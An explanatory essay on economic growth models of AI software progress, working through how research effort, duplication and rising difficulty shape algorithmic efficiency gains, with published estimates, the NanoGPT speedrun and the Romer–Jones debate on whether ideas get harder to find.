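# How research effort drives AI progress: growth models with fixed, doubled and divided effort

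## What do these models describe, and in what quantities?

Growth models of AI research are equations that relate the pace of AI progress to research effort. A modeller enters the number of researchers, how much they get in each other's way and how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and the equations give a curve of progress over months or years. The equations come from economics, where they help explain why economies grow. AI forecasters now use them to ask whether AI progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down, especially once AI systems do much of the research.

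The answer matters for policy as well as forecasting. Most proposals for governing AI rely on computer hardware, for example by tracking chips or requiring safety tests for systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If software alone can improve very fast on existing chips, such thresholds go out of date quickly. This is a central worry in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the main attempts to answer the question quantitatively.

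### Computing power, data and software

AI systems improve when developers use more computing power, use more or better data, or find better software. Computing power grows when companies spend more on it and when chip designers get more of it from each dollar. Forethought uses "software" for nearly everything other than the hardware: the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the methods for obtaining good data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding", the surrounding code that lets a model use a web browser or work in a chain with other models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was basically a larger version of its predecessor, GPT-2, and the increase in scale alone took it from incoherent text to working computer code. ChatGPT, by contrast, owed much to software, since OpenAI made it by adapting an existing model to hold a conversation.

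The models mainly describe software, partly because it could improve fastest. More computing power requires factories, electricity and money, whereas a better algorithm can run on the chips a company already owns. Many of the calculations therefore hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, although nobody expects hardware to stay fixed in reality.

Data gets the least attention. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models software and computing power as inputs to AI development and lists the absence of data as a limitation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes data as an input that could run short and hold capabilities back, but it also cites Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets developers achieve more with the same amount of data. Whether a data shortage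 will limit progress is an open question, and a model without data will be too optimistic if good data turns out to be scarce.

### Capability and efficiency

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a language model with half the computing power. Her company could then train the same model as before at half the cost. This would be a gain in efficiency, the useful output an AI system gives per unit of computing power. Or the company could spend as much as before on a larger model that would have cost twice as much under the old method. The larger model could probably do things the smaller one couldn't, which would be a gain in capability, meaning what the system can do at all.

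OpenAI's products include examples of both. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a faster and cheaper model similar to GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was a better one. Forethought, which uses this example, adds that developers tend to get much more excited about the second kind of improvement.

Efficiency can be measured both for training a model and for running the finished model. OpenAI measured both for image recognition. The computing power needed to run a system at a constant level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the computing power needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Both kinds of efficiency doubled about every 15 or 16 months, but the two rates need not match. If a company uses every improvement in training efficiency to train a larger model, the resulting system may well need more computing power to run.

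Davidson combines software and hardware into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. In his example, one arithmetic operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. For the largest training runs, he splits effective compute into software quality, computing power per dollar, and dollars spent. If each doubles, effective compute rises eightfold.

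These models also usually use effective compute to link efficiency to capability. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI system able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to perform 20% of them, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. This relies on the strong assumption that some amount of computing power, however enormous, would have been enough even with the algorithms of 2020. On that assumption, better software only reduces the computing power needed for a capability, and never makes possible one that no amount of computing power could have produced before.

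The growth models represent the state of software with a single number, A. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. By their figures, the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on this measure. Using a single number is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that training efficiency has grown 1.5-fold a year for small AI models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest, which would mean that A depends on the size of the AI model.

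Forethought thinks new capabilities have added much more to AI's usefulness than efficiency gains on existing ones, but efficiency is the part researchers can measure. It therefore counts a capability gain as a "doubling" of software if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as a doubling of efficiency would. This keeps the equations simple but leaves open how to convert capability gains into efficiency doublings. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the amount of AI labour grows but its quality stays the same, and that a real model of rising intelligence is still missing. He adds that the efficiency model gives something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

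### Growth rates, doubling times and elasticities

A growth rate is the proportional increase in a quantity over a stated time, such as 1% a month. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. At 1% a month, it is about 70 months.

Percentages are awkward for fast growth because they compound, so two years of 200% growth make 800%. Log points can be added instead. They are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new level and the old, so a doubling is 69 log points, a tripling is 110, and two triplings in a row are 220. Cunningham and colleagues follow this convention when they write a yearly tripling of A as a growth rate of ln 3. For illustration, their 700-fold rise over seven years converts to 655 log points, or about 94 a year, which is a doubling roughly every nine months. For small changes, log points and percentages are nearly equal, so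 growth of 1% a month is 0.995 log points a month.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more researchers speed up progress by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. When an equation raises an input to a constant power, that power is the elasticity.

### The central equation

Most of the models start from this equation:

rate of change of A = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

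The left-hand side is how much the software level rises per unit of time. On the right, the constant δ (delta) is a researcher's productivity. It sets the overall speed, and modellers usually choose it so that the curve starts at the pace observed today.

L is research effort, the human or artificial labour that goes into AI research. Its exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists generally put λ below 1 because two laboratories may pursue the same idea and large groups spend time on coordination, a problem they call "stepping on toes". For example, if λ is 0.5 and a team improves software by 1% a month, doubling the team multiplies its speed by the square root of two, so progress immediately rises to about 1.4% a month.

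The last term covers the influence of past progress on present progress, and the exponent is easier to read after dividing both sides by A. That gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ ÷ A^β

β (beta) is the difficulty parameter. When it is zero, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate, so a team of constant size keeps raising A by 1% a month. When it is above zero, the easy discoveries are made first, so each further percentage point takes more work. With β at 0.5, the same team raises A by only 0.5% a month once A has quadrupled, and with β at 1, by only 0.25%. When β is 1, the team still adds the same absolute amount to A every month, but that amount is a shrinking share of the total.

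Solving the equation shows how much a fixed team achieves over decades, but the sign of β is enough to tell whether its progress speeds up or slows down. Historical evidence indicates that β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from farming to semiconductors in which steady progress has required more and more researchers.

The ratio of the two parameters, λ divided by β, is called returns to research, or r. A high r means that extra effort buys a lot and that problems get harder only slowly. Forethought reads it as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, and explains it by counting research in papers. Suppose the first doubling of software takes 2 papers. If the next takes 6 and the one after that 18, difficulty triples each time, and r works out at about 0.63. If the second takes only 3 papers and the costs keep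 rising by half, r is about 1.7. Where each doubling needs exactly twice the research of the last, r is 1. (These values are illustrative calculations and leave duplication aside.)

In practice r is attractive because it can be calculated from two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues show that when A has grown at a steady pace, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled every year while software doubled twice a year, r would be 2, and we wouldn't need to know λ or β separately. But fields with the same r can respond differently to a sudden change in effort. Doubling the team speeds up progress by 41% in a field where λ and β are both 0.5, and by 100% in a field where both are 1.

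Some letters mean different things in different papers. In the chapters that follow, as in Forethought's work, r always means λ/β. Ord uses r for the exponent on A, which becomes 1 + λ − β once AI systems supply the research labour. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.4, r is 2 in the first sense and 1.4 in Ord's. Both versions cross 1 where λ equals β, which makes them easier to confuse. C also has two meanings, computing power in Ord's equations and capability in those of Cunningham and colleagues.

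### Where the models come from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Computer scientists including Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec later wrote versions of this feedback as differential equations, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates when intelligence is reinvested in making more intelligence.

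The central equation comes instead from growth theory, which around 1990 implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that this did not match the record of industrialised countries and modified a model by the economist Paul Romer to fit the evidence. In the notation above, the older prediction corresponds to a β of zero, and Jones's change makes β positive. Long-run growth then depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, and so ultimately on population growth.

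Davidson applied equations of this kind to AI research. He simulated software progress, hardware progress and spending together to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The simulations gave a median of about three years. His personal estimate had the same median but remained very uncertain, ranging from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th.

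Later work has focused on the software loop and the conditions under which it sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues hold all outside inputs fixed and distinguish three cases: as A rises, its growth rate can fall, stay constant or rise. They call the third case self-sustaining acceleration. Good assumed something like it would happen once machines could do the design work. In the equations, whether it happens depends on how β compares with the strength of the feedback, so progress may slow down even if an AI system can do all the research.

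## How much does a steady monthly improvement add up to over decades?

If β is zero and the research team stays the same size, software improves by the same percentage every month. This is the simplest case of the central equation, and working it out takes only arithmetic. A monthly improvement of g multiplies the software level by 1 + g, and T years contain 12T months, so

final level ÷ starting level = (1 + g)^(12T)

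In the running example, g is 0.01 and T is 30, so the final level is about 36 times the starting level (1.01^360). The table shows the same calculation for faster rates.

| Monthly improvement | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 times | 10.9 times | 36 times |
| 2% | 10.8 times | 116 times | 1,248 times |
| 5% | 349 times | 122,000 times | 42 million times |
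| 10% | 92,700 times | 8.6 billion times | 800 trillion times |

Doubling the monthly rate roughly squares the final multiple. Two months of growth at g multiply the level by (1 + g)², which is 1 + 2g + g², and for small g this is almost the same as one month at 2g. Thirty years at 2% therefore achieve nearly as much as sixty years at 1%. The match is worse at high rates, where g² is no longer negligible. Squaring the ten-year figure for 5% gives 122,000, but ten years at 10% give only 92,700. (In log points the rule is exact.)

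Long projections are fragile because errors in the monthly rate compound. If a forecaster assumes 1% a month and the true rate is 1.1%, software becomes 51 times better after 30 years instead of the predicted 36. If the true rate is 2%, the forecast is too low by a factor of 35. The time needed to reach a fixed target is much less sensitive to the rate, since doubling the rate only halves the time. Software becomes 100 times better after about 39 years at 1% a month and after about 19 years at 2%.

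### When gains multiply and when they add

The formula assumes that each month's gain builds on all earlier gains. If each month instead added 1% of the starting level, the software would be 4.6 times as good after 30 years, not 36 times as good as it would be with compounding. Its growth rate would have fallen from 1% a month to about 0.2%. A team of constant size produces this pattern when β is 1.

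Improvements to algorithms multiply when they remove different kinds of waste. If one change halves the computing power a training run needs and an unrelated change halves it again, the run needs a quarter of the original amount. But if two changes partly fix the same problem, the second saves less once the first is in place.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small language models. They measured the savings from several well-known changes, one at a time, on a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They also measured the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, the type researchers mostly used for language before it. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the changes at once was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

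Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) shows a similar gap. They trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, but the two together were worth only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying separately measured gains is therefore likely to overestimate the total, so it is safer to measure one system as the improvements accumulate.

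### A worked case: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has a record of this kind. Contributors try to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. Over that period the training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. The 82nd root of 33 is about 1.044, so the average gain per record was about 4.4%. A gain of that size saved about two minutes at the start and less than four seconds by the end.

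In an earlier note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speed-up, by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. Much of the contest's progress therefore came from catching up with research others had already done.

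The average of 4.4% per record also combines large early gains with much smaller later ones. By METR's figures, the records after number 19, which date from January 2025 onwards, cut the training time by 57%, a 2.3-fold speed-up. The first 19 therefore account for a speed-up of about 14-fold. The early records added around 15% each and the later ones around 1.3%. The later progress was also uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth.

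Over the full 23 months, the speedrun improved by about 16% a month. Ten more years at that pace would shorten an 80-second training run to about a microsecond, so the rate can't continue for long. The rate also depends on the starting point. Computing efficiency on the task has risen only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since the original GPT-2 of 2019, or 4 to 4.5% a month, according to two analyses that METR cites. The difference doesn't seem to come from counting time instead of computation, because the rough AI-generated estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggest that most of the speed-up within the contest came from doing fewer computing operations.

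METR also estimated how much work a gain takes. Two prolific contributors said they had spent an average of about 24 hours on each of six records, which together improved speed by 9.8%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, and multiplied those estimates by 1.58 because they were lower than the contributors' own figures. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1% gained since January 2025, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The early records cost only about $200 per 1%, since other researchers had already done the hard part.

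METR calls the 16-hour figure highly uncertain and probably too low, because it leaves out background research and time spent talking through ideas. The effort needed for each 1% improvement barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β close to zero over that range. This surprised METR, which doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

If it did hold, one person working two days a month could keep up the running example's 1% monthly improvement. Over 30 years, that would take only 5,760 hours, or about three years of full-time work. But the resulting 36-fold gain requires five doublings of speed, and METR's evidence covers one.

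### Published rates of algorithmic progress

Published estimates usually give a halving time or a yearly factor. If the computing power needed for a fixed result halves every h months, the monthly improvement is 2^(1/h) − 1. If efficiency rises by a factor of F in a year, the monthly improvement is F^(1/12) − 1. The monthly rates below are published estimates converted with these formulas.

The best-known estimate of the monthly improvement comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a preprint by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its size, training data and publication date. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, an improvement of 8.6% a month. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months,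 or about 17% to 5% a month.

In the version that Ho and colleagues later published at NeurIPS, the same preferred model gives a halving time of 6.1 months, or an improvement of 12% a month. The earlier and later figures are both well within the original interval, but over ten years the earlier one compounds to 20,000-fold and the later one to about 835,000-fold.

The later estimates are even further apart. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of the largest models, or 2.1-fold a year. For small models, they found a gain of less than 100-fold over the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score and estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Its estimate was ninefold a year, with a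 range of 3 to 40, when it followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, guesses that the rate is around tenfold a year, including improvements made after the initial training. The author gives an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold, and warns that they might give a different answer on another day.

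| Estimate | Yearly factor | Monthly rate | Ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 3.8% | 91 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 6.4% | 1,700 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 preprint | 2.7 | 8.6% | 20,000 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 16% | 60 million times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 21% | 10 billion times |

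### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the disagreement is statistical. Researchers have to infer efficiency from a model's capability, release date and training compute, and developers often keep the last of these secret. The 2025 calculation by Ho and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They assume that

capability = k · log(training compute) + b

where k is the value of extra computing power and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated that b rose by 0.297 a year and that k was 0.168. The yearly gain in efficiency is then e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold. But their k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. For illustration, if b rises at the same speed, the lower value gives a gain of about twelvefold a year and the higher value about fourfold.

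Comparisons between individual models can be much more misleading. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend gives an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. The same review reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 estimate treats every laboratory as having equally good software at any given date. Some are ahead of others, and he argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

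Gundlach and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, about what a rate of algorithmic progress means. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and training data, added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for.

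The computing power behind notable AI models grew about fourfold a year. Each increase made the Transformer look better relative to the LSTM, even in years without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers trained with more and more compute. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to a standard Transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

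If this is right, a large part of the measured 8.6% a month comes from buying more chips. The main weakness is that the experiments were small, so the conclusion relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of training compute, as Epoch AI points out. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms.

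Better data is a more natural explanation for that year, and Patel and Han attribute most of the efficiency gain in their experiments to it. They caution that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones. Most of the datasets they tested were also selected from the same archive of web pages, so this kind of progress uses up a finite stock. Their overall rate may also be low because they worked at a scale too small for some improvements to show and tested on fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

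Measured efficiency gains also depend on which training compute researchers count. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. If researchers count only the small model's training, this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but that count omits the compute used to train the large model.

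A growth model that holds computing power fixed should probably start from the lower rates in the table, because the higher ones include gains that developers could get only by scaling up. But the lower rates also leave out most of the work developers do after initial training, which has recently been a major source of progress.

### Can one rate hold for decades?

The historical record is too short to settle this. In 2024, Ho and colleagues checked whether progress had sped up or slowed down at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced change only in 2017, but noted that their method could easily have missed smaller ones. They extrapolated their results to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but warned that their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

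Progress may have sped up more recently. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the capability of the best models had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. This growth includes gains from computing power as well as software. Their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

Forecasters have nevertheless had to assume a long-run rate. In her 2020 biological-anchors forecast, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. She then projected when better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets would make training one feasible, with a median of around 2050. According to Epoch AI, she lowered her estimate of software progress, partly because gains on benchmarks may overstate gains in real use.

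The writer Scott Alexander later concluded that Cotra had underestimated software progress, and that her date may have been more than a decade too late as a result. Epoch AI puts her latest estimate in the 2030s. These comparisons are with newer estimates, which disagree widely with each other, rather than with an actual outcome.

Round numbers, which are not Cotra's, show how an error in the rate could move a date by that much. Suppose the target requires ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers had in 2020, and that hardware and spending contribute 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms double in efficiency every two years, the pace of Moore's law, the target is about 29 years away. If they double every 8.4 months, it is 16 years away. The date moves by only 13 years, even though the two assumptions give algorithmic efficiencies that differ by a factor of more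 than 200 million after 30 years.

### How a ceiling bends the curve

No task can take less than zero computing power, so efficiency must stop compounding at some point. At 8.6% a month, efficiency would grow about 8 trillion-fold in 30 years, or 13 orders of magnitude. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought guesses that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains will remain once AI systems can do all AI research. About four of these would make AI training as efficient as human learning. The rest depend on how far software could improve beyond that, and Forethought admits that this part of its estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

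Improving by 8.6% a month for 30 years adds up to thirteen orders of magnitude, which is within the range, so it isn't obviously impossible. The range also starts from a future date, so any progress before then would add to it. The faster published rates are harder to sustain, because sixfold a year would require 23 orders of magnitude in 30 years and tenfold a year would require 30.

The standard way to add a ceiling is logistic growth. If K is the highest level software can reach, then

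growth rate of A = g · (1 − A/K)

While A is far below the ceiling K, the term in brackets is close to one and growth is almost exponential. The growth rate falls to half of g when A reaches half of K, and it approaches zero as A approaches K. Suppose the software in the running example can reach at most 100 times its starting level. It then reaches 3.2 times that level after 10 years, 9.9 times after 20 and 27 times after 30, when it would have reached 36 times without a ceiling. If the ceiling is ten times the starting level, the figures are 2.7, 5.5 and 8.0.

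A ceiling also makes the level after 30 years less sensitive to the monthly rate. With a limit of 100 times the starting level, software that improves at 2% a month ends up at 93 times that level, only 3.5 times as high as software that improves at 1%. Without a limit, it ends up 35 times as high.

Growth on a logistic curve slows noticeably only near the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its original value. If the ceiling were 13 orders of magnitude away and software improved by 8.6% a month, progress would look steady for almost 28 years and then level off within a few more. A long run of steady improvement is therefore weak evidence that the limit is far away.

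Forethought uses a more gradual ceiling in its simulations. It lowers the returns to research, r, by the same amount every time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore gets harder throughout, instead of mainly near the limit. Forethought says this could be too aggressive or too conservative, and there is no data from near a ceiling to show which of the two shapes is more accurate.

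## What does a research team of fixed size achieve, and what does doubling it change?

A ceiling slows software progress mainly when the software gets close to it, whereas rising difficulty (β above zero) slows a team of fixed size from its first month. The central equation gives the exact size of this slowdown.

To solve the equation for constant L, multiply both sides by β · A^(β−1). The left-hand side becomes the rate of change of A^β, and the right-hand side becomes β · δ · L^λ, which is constant. So A^β rises by the same amount every month:

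A^β = A0^β + β · δ · L^λ · t

Here A0 is the starting level and t is time in months. When β is zero, both sides of the formula equal one, so it does not determine A. The original equation then gives exponential growth, A = A0 · e^(δ · L^λ · t).

In the running example, A0 is 1 and progress starts at 1% a month, so δ · L^λ is 0.01, which adds up to 3.6 over 360 months. With β at zero, software becomes e^3.6, or 36.6, times as good. (The earlier figure was 36 because growth compounded monthly rather than continuously.) With β at 0.5, the square root of A rises from 1 to 2.8, so A reaches 7.8. With β at 1, A rises by 3.6 to 4.6.

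| Difficulty (β) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Growth rate after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 times | 11.0 times | 36.6 times | 1% a month |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times | 4.8 times | 7.8 times | 0.36% a month |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 3.4 times | 4.6 times | 0.22% a month |

Growth in A compounds only if each doubling takes no longer than the one before. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. When β is 0, every doubling takes 69 months. When β is 0.5, the first takes 83 months, the second 117 and the third 166. When β is 1, they take 100, 200 and 400 months.

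The growth rate halves after 1 ÷ (β · g) months, where g is the starting rate. This is 200 months in the running example if β is 0.5. A field that moves faster uses up its easy discoveries sooner, so it also slows down sooner. The laboratories that build the most advanced AI have not seen how quickly they would slow down with a fixed staff, because they keep hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at these laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If one of these laboratories had been tripling its software level every year and then froze its research effort, its growth rate would halve in under two years with β at 0.5.

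### Doubling the team

Doubling the number of researchers immediately multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The table gives the software level after 30 years in each case, assuming the original team's growth rate starts at 1% a month.

| Difficulty (β) | Original team | Doubled team, λ = 1 | Doubled team, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6 times | 1,340 times | 163 times |
| 0.5 | 7.8 times | 21 times | 12.6 times |
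| 1 | 4.6 times | 8.2 times | 6.1 times |

When β is zero, the larger team always improves software faster than the smaller one, and its lead grows without limit. When β is above zero, the two rates of improvement converge, because the larger team makes the easy discoveries sooner and is then left with the hard problems. With β and λ both at 1, the larger team improves software twice as fast as the original team at first, but after 30 years its rate is 0.24% a month, compared with 0.22% for the original team.

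After a long time, the starting term A0^β hardly matters, and A is close to (β · δ · L^λ · t)^(1/β). Doubling L then multiplies A by 2^(λ/β), or 2^r. If λ is 1, that factor is 4 when β is 0.5 and 2 when β is 1. The 30-year factors in the table, 2.7 and 1.8, are still below these values. If λ is 0.5, the eventual factors fall to 2 and 1.4.

When team size L is fixed, L and time t enter the solution only as the product L^λ · t, so doubling the team has the same effect as giving the original team 2^λ times as long. If λ is 1, the doubled team reaches any target in half the time, however fast problems get harder. To make software ten times better, the original team would need 19 years if β is zero, 36 if β is 0.5 and 75 if β is 1, while the doubled team would need about 10, 18 and 37. Of these three cases, doubling saves the most years when β is 1, even though it then raises the final level least,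 by a one-time factor of two. If λ is 0.5, doubling saves only 29% of the time.

### A team that keeps growing

A team can hold its pace against rising difficulty if it keeps growing. The growth rate of A is δ · L^λ ÷ A^β, so it stays constant when L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. The first of these grows at λ times the team's growth rate, and the second at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

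growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of the team = r × growth rate of the team

To sustain progress of 1% a month for 30 years, a team with r at 2 has to grow by 0.5% a month and ends up six times as large. With r at 1, it ends up 36.6 times as large. With r at 0.5, it ends up 1,340 times as large, which may be unaffordable.

Progress tends towards this rate. If software improves faster than r times the team's growth rate, difficulty rises faster than effort and progress slows, and if software improves more slowly than that, progress speeds up. The adjustment can take decades. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and a team has been growing by 0.5% a month for long enough that its software improves by a steady 1% a month. The team then starts to grow by 1% a month. Progress will eventually reach 2% a month, but it is only 1.3% after five years and 1.5% after ten. Dividing software's growth rate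 by the team's after ten years would therefore give an r of 1.5, when its true value is 2. This method is unreliable for a laboratory that has recently changed its pace of hiring.

### The dispute over β

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) is the usual source for a β of zero. Romer started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. In his model, the flow of new ideas is proportional to both the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas, so a fixed number of researchers keeps an economy growing at a constant rate forever. He admitted that this unending growth was closer to an assumption than a result, since he got it by making the flow of new ideas exactly proportional to the existing stock.

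Jones objected in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had risen roughly fivefold since 1950 with no lasting increase in economic growth. In his own version of the model, past ideas still make research more productive, but productivity rises less than proportionally with the stock of ideas.

Over a few decades, a small positive β gives results similar to a β of zero. With λ at 1 and β at 0.05, the running example reaches 27 times its starting level after 30 years, compared with 36.6 times when β is exactly zero. These would be very hard to tell apart in real data. The theories' predictions differ completely in the very long run, but over a few decades the size of β matters much more than whether it is positive.

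Later growth theorists defended most of Romer's account by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of product and spreads its researchers across them. If each product has the same number of researchers as before, it should improve at the same rate as before, and a rise in the total number of researchers would not show whether ideas are getting harder to find. Testing this requires tracking the number of researchers working on a single product and how fast it improves.

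*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Its best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s onwards, but by the end of the period studied, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor.

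Duplication alone doesn't seem to explain why chips improved no faster with 18 times as many researchers. If difficulty had not risen (β = 0) and λ were 0.5, chips should have improved about four times as fast. For chips to improve no faster with β at zero, λ would also have to be zero, meaning the extra researchers contributed nothing.

The same figures also imply a small β. If chip density doubled every two years for a little over four decades, it doubled about 21 times, while an 18-fold rise in researchers is just over four doublings of effort. The rule for steady growth then gives an r of about 5, or a β of 0.2 if λ is 1. Each doubling of density needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. Research productivity in the chip industry therefore collapsed even though returns to research were very high. Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but how much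 more effort each doubling needs depends on how fast productivity falls compared with how fast the technology improves.

I would not read too much into that r of 5 for a sudden change in effort, however.

The chip industry planned around a two-year schedule and hired whoever it needed to meet it, so its history shows how much hiring a steady pace required, not the effect of suddenly doubling a team. This evidence also covers only hardware. For software and AI algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues cite separate historical estimates, which also put β above zero. METR's figures from the NanoGPT speedrun are an exception, with β close to zero, but they cover only one doubling.

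### More researchers or faster ones

The steady-growth rule gives only the ratio of λ to β, so a record of smooth growth isn't enough to tell how large λ is. Measuring λ requires a sudden change in effort, because the first effects of such a change appear before β has much influence. Sudden changes are rare, and other things usually change at the same time.

Duplicated ideas and time spent on coordination are two reasons to expect λ to be below 1. Another is that some work has to happen in order, since a researcher can't follow up a result that nobody has obtained yet. A laboratory that hires its best candidates first will also gain less from later recruits.

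Most of these problems come from people working in parallel. A team whose members all work twice as fast has no more duplication or meetings than before, and it finishes the same sequence of steps in half the time. The rate of progress should therefore rise in proportion to researchers' speed, but only in proportion to their number raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, while quadrupling their speed quadruples it. With the same λ, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress tenfold if it consists entirely of extra people, and about 32-fold if it consists of ten times as many people, each working ten times as fast.

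Human teams can increase their research effort by little except adding people, so the historical evidence on λ shows the effect of adding researchers. Developers can run AI systems faster as well as in more copies, so a λ measured on human teams may be too low for AI systems. This holds only if the rest of the work speeds up too. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast but waits just as long for each training run gets much less than a tenfold speedup, which is one way computing power limits research.

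### What researchers contribute, estimated from payrolls

One attempt to put a number on the value of researchers uses no record of discoveries to set it. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the output of AI research as

output = productivity · K^0.2 · L^0.8

where K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of people in relevant jobs. The exponents come from American industry accounts. In a competitive market, an input's share of income should equal its elasticity, and payroll makes up about 80% of the value added by research and development firms. In the economy as a whole it makes up about 55%.

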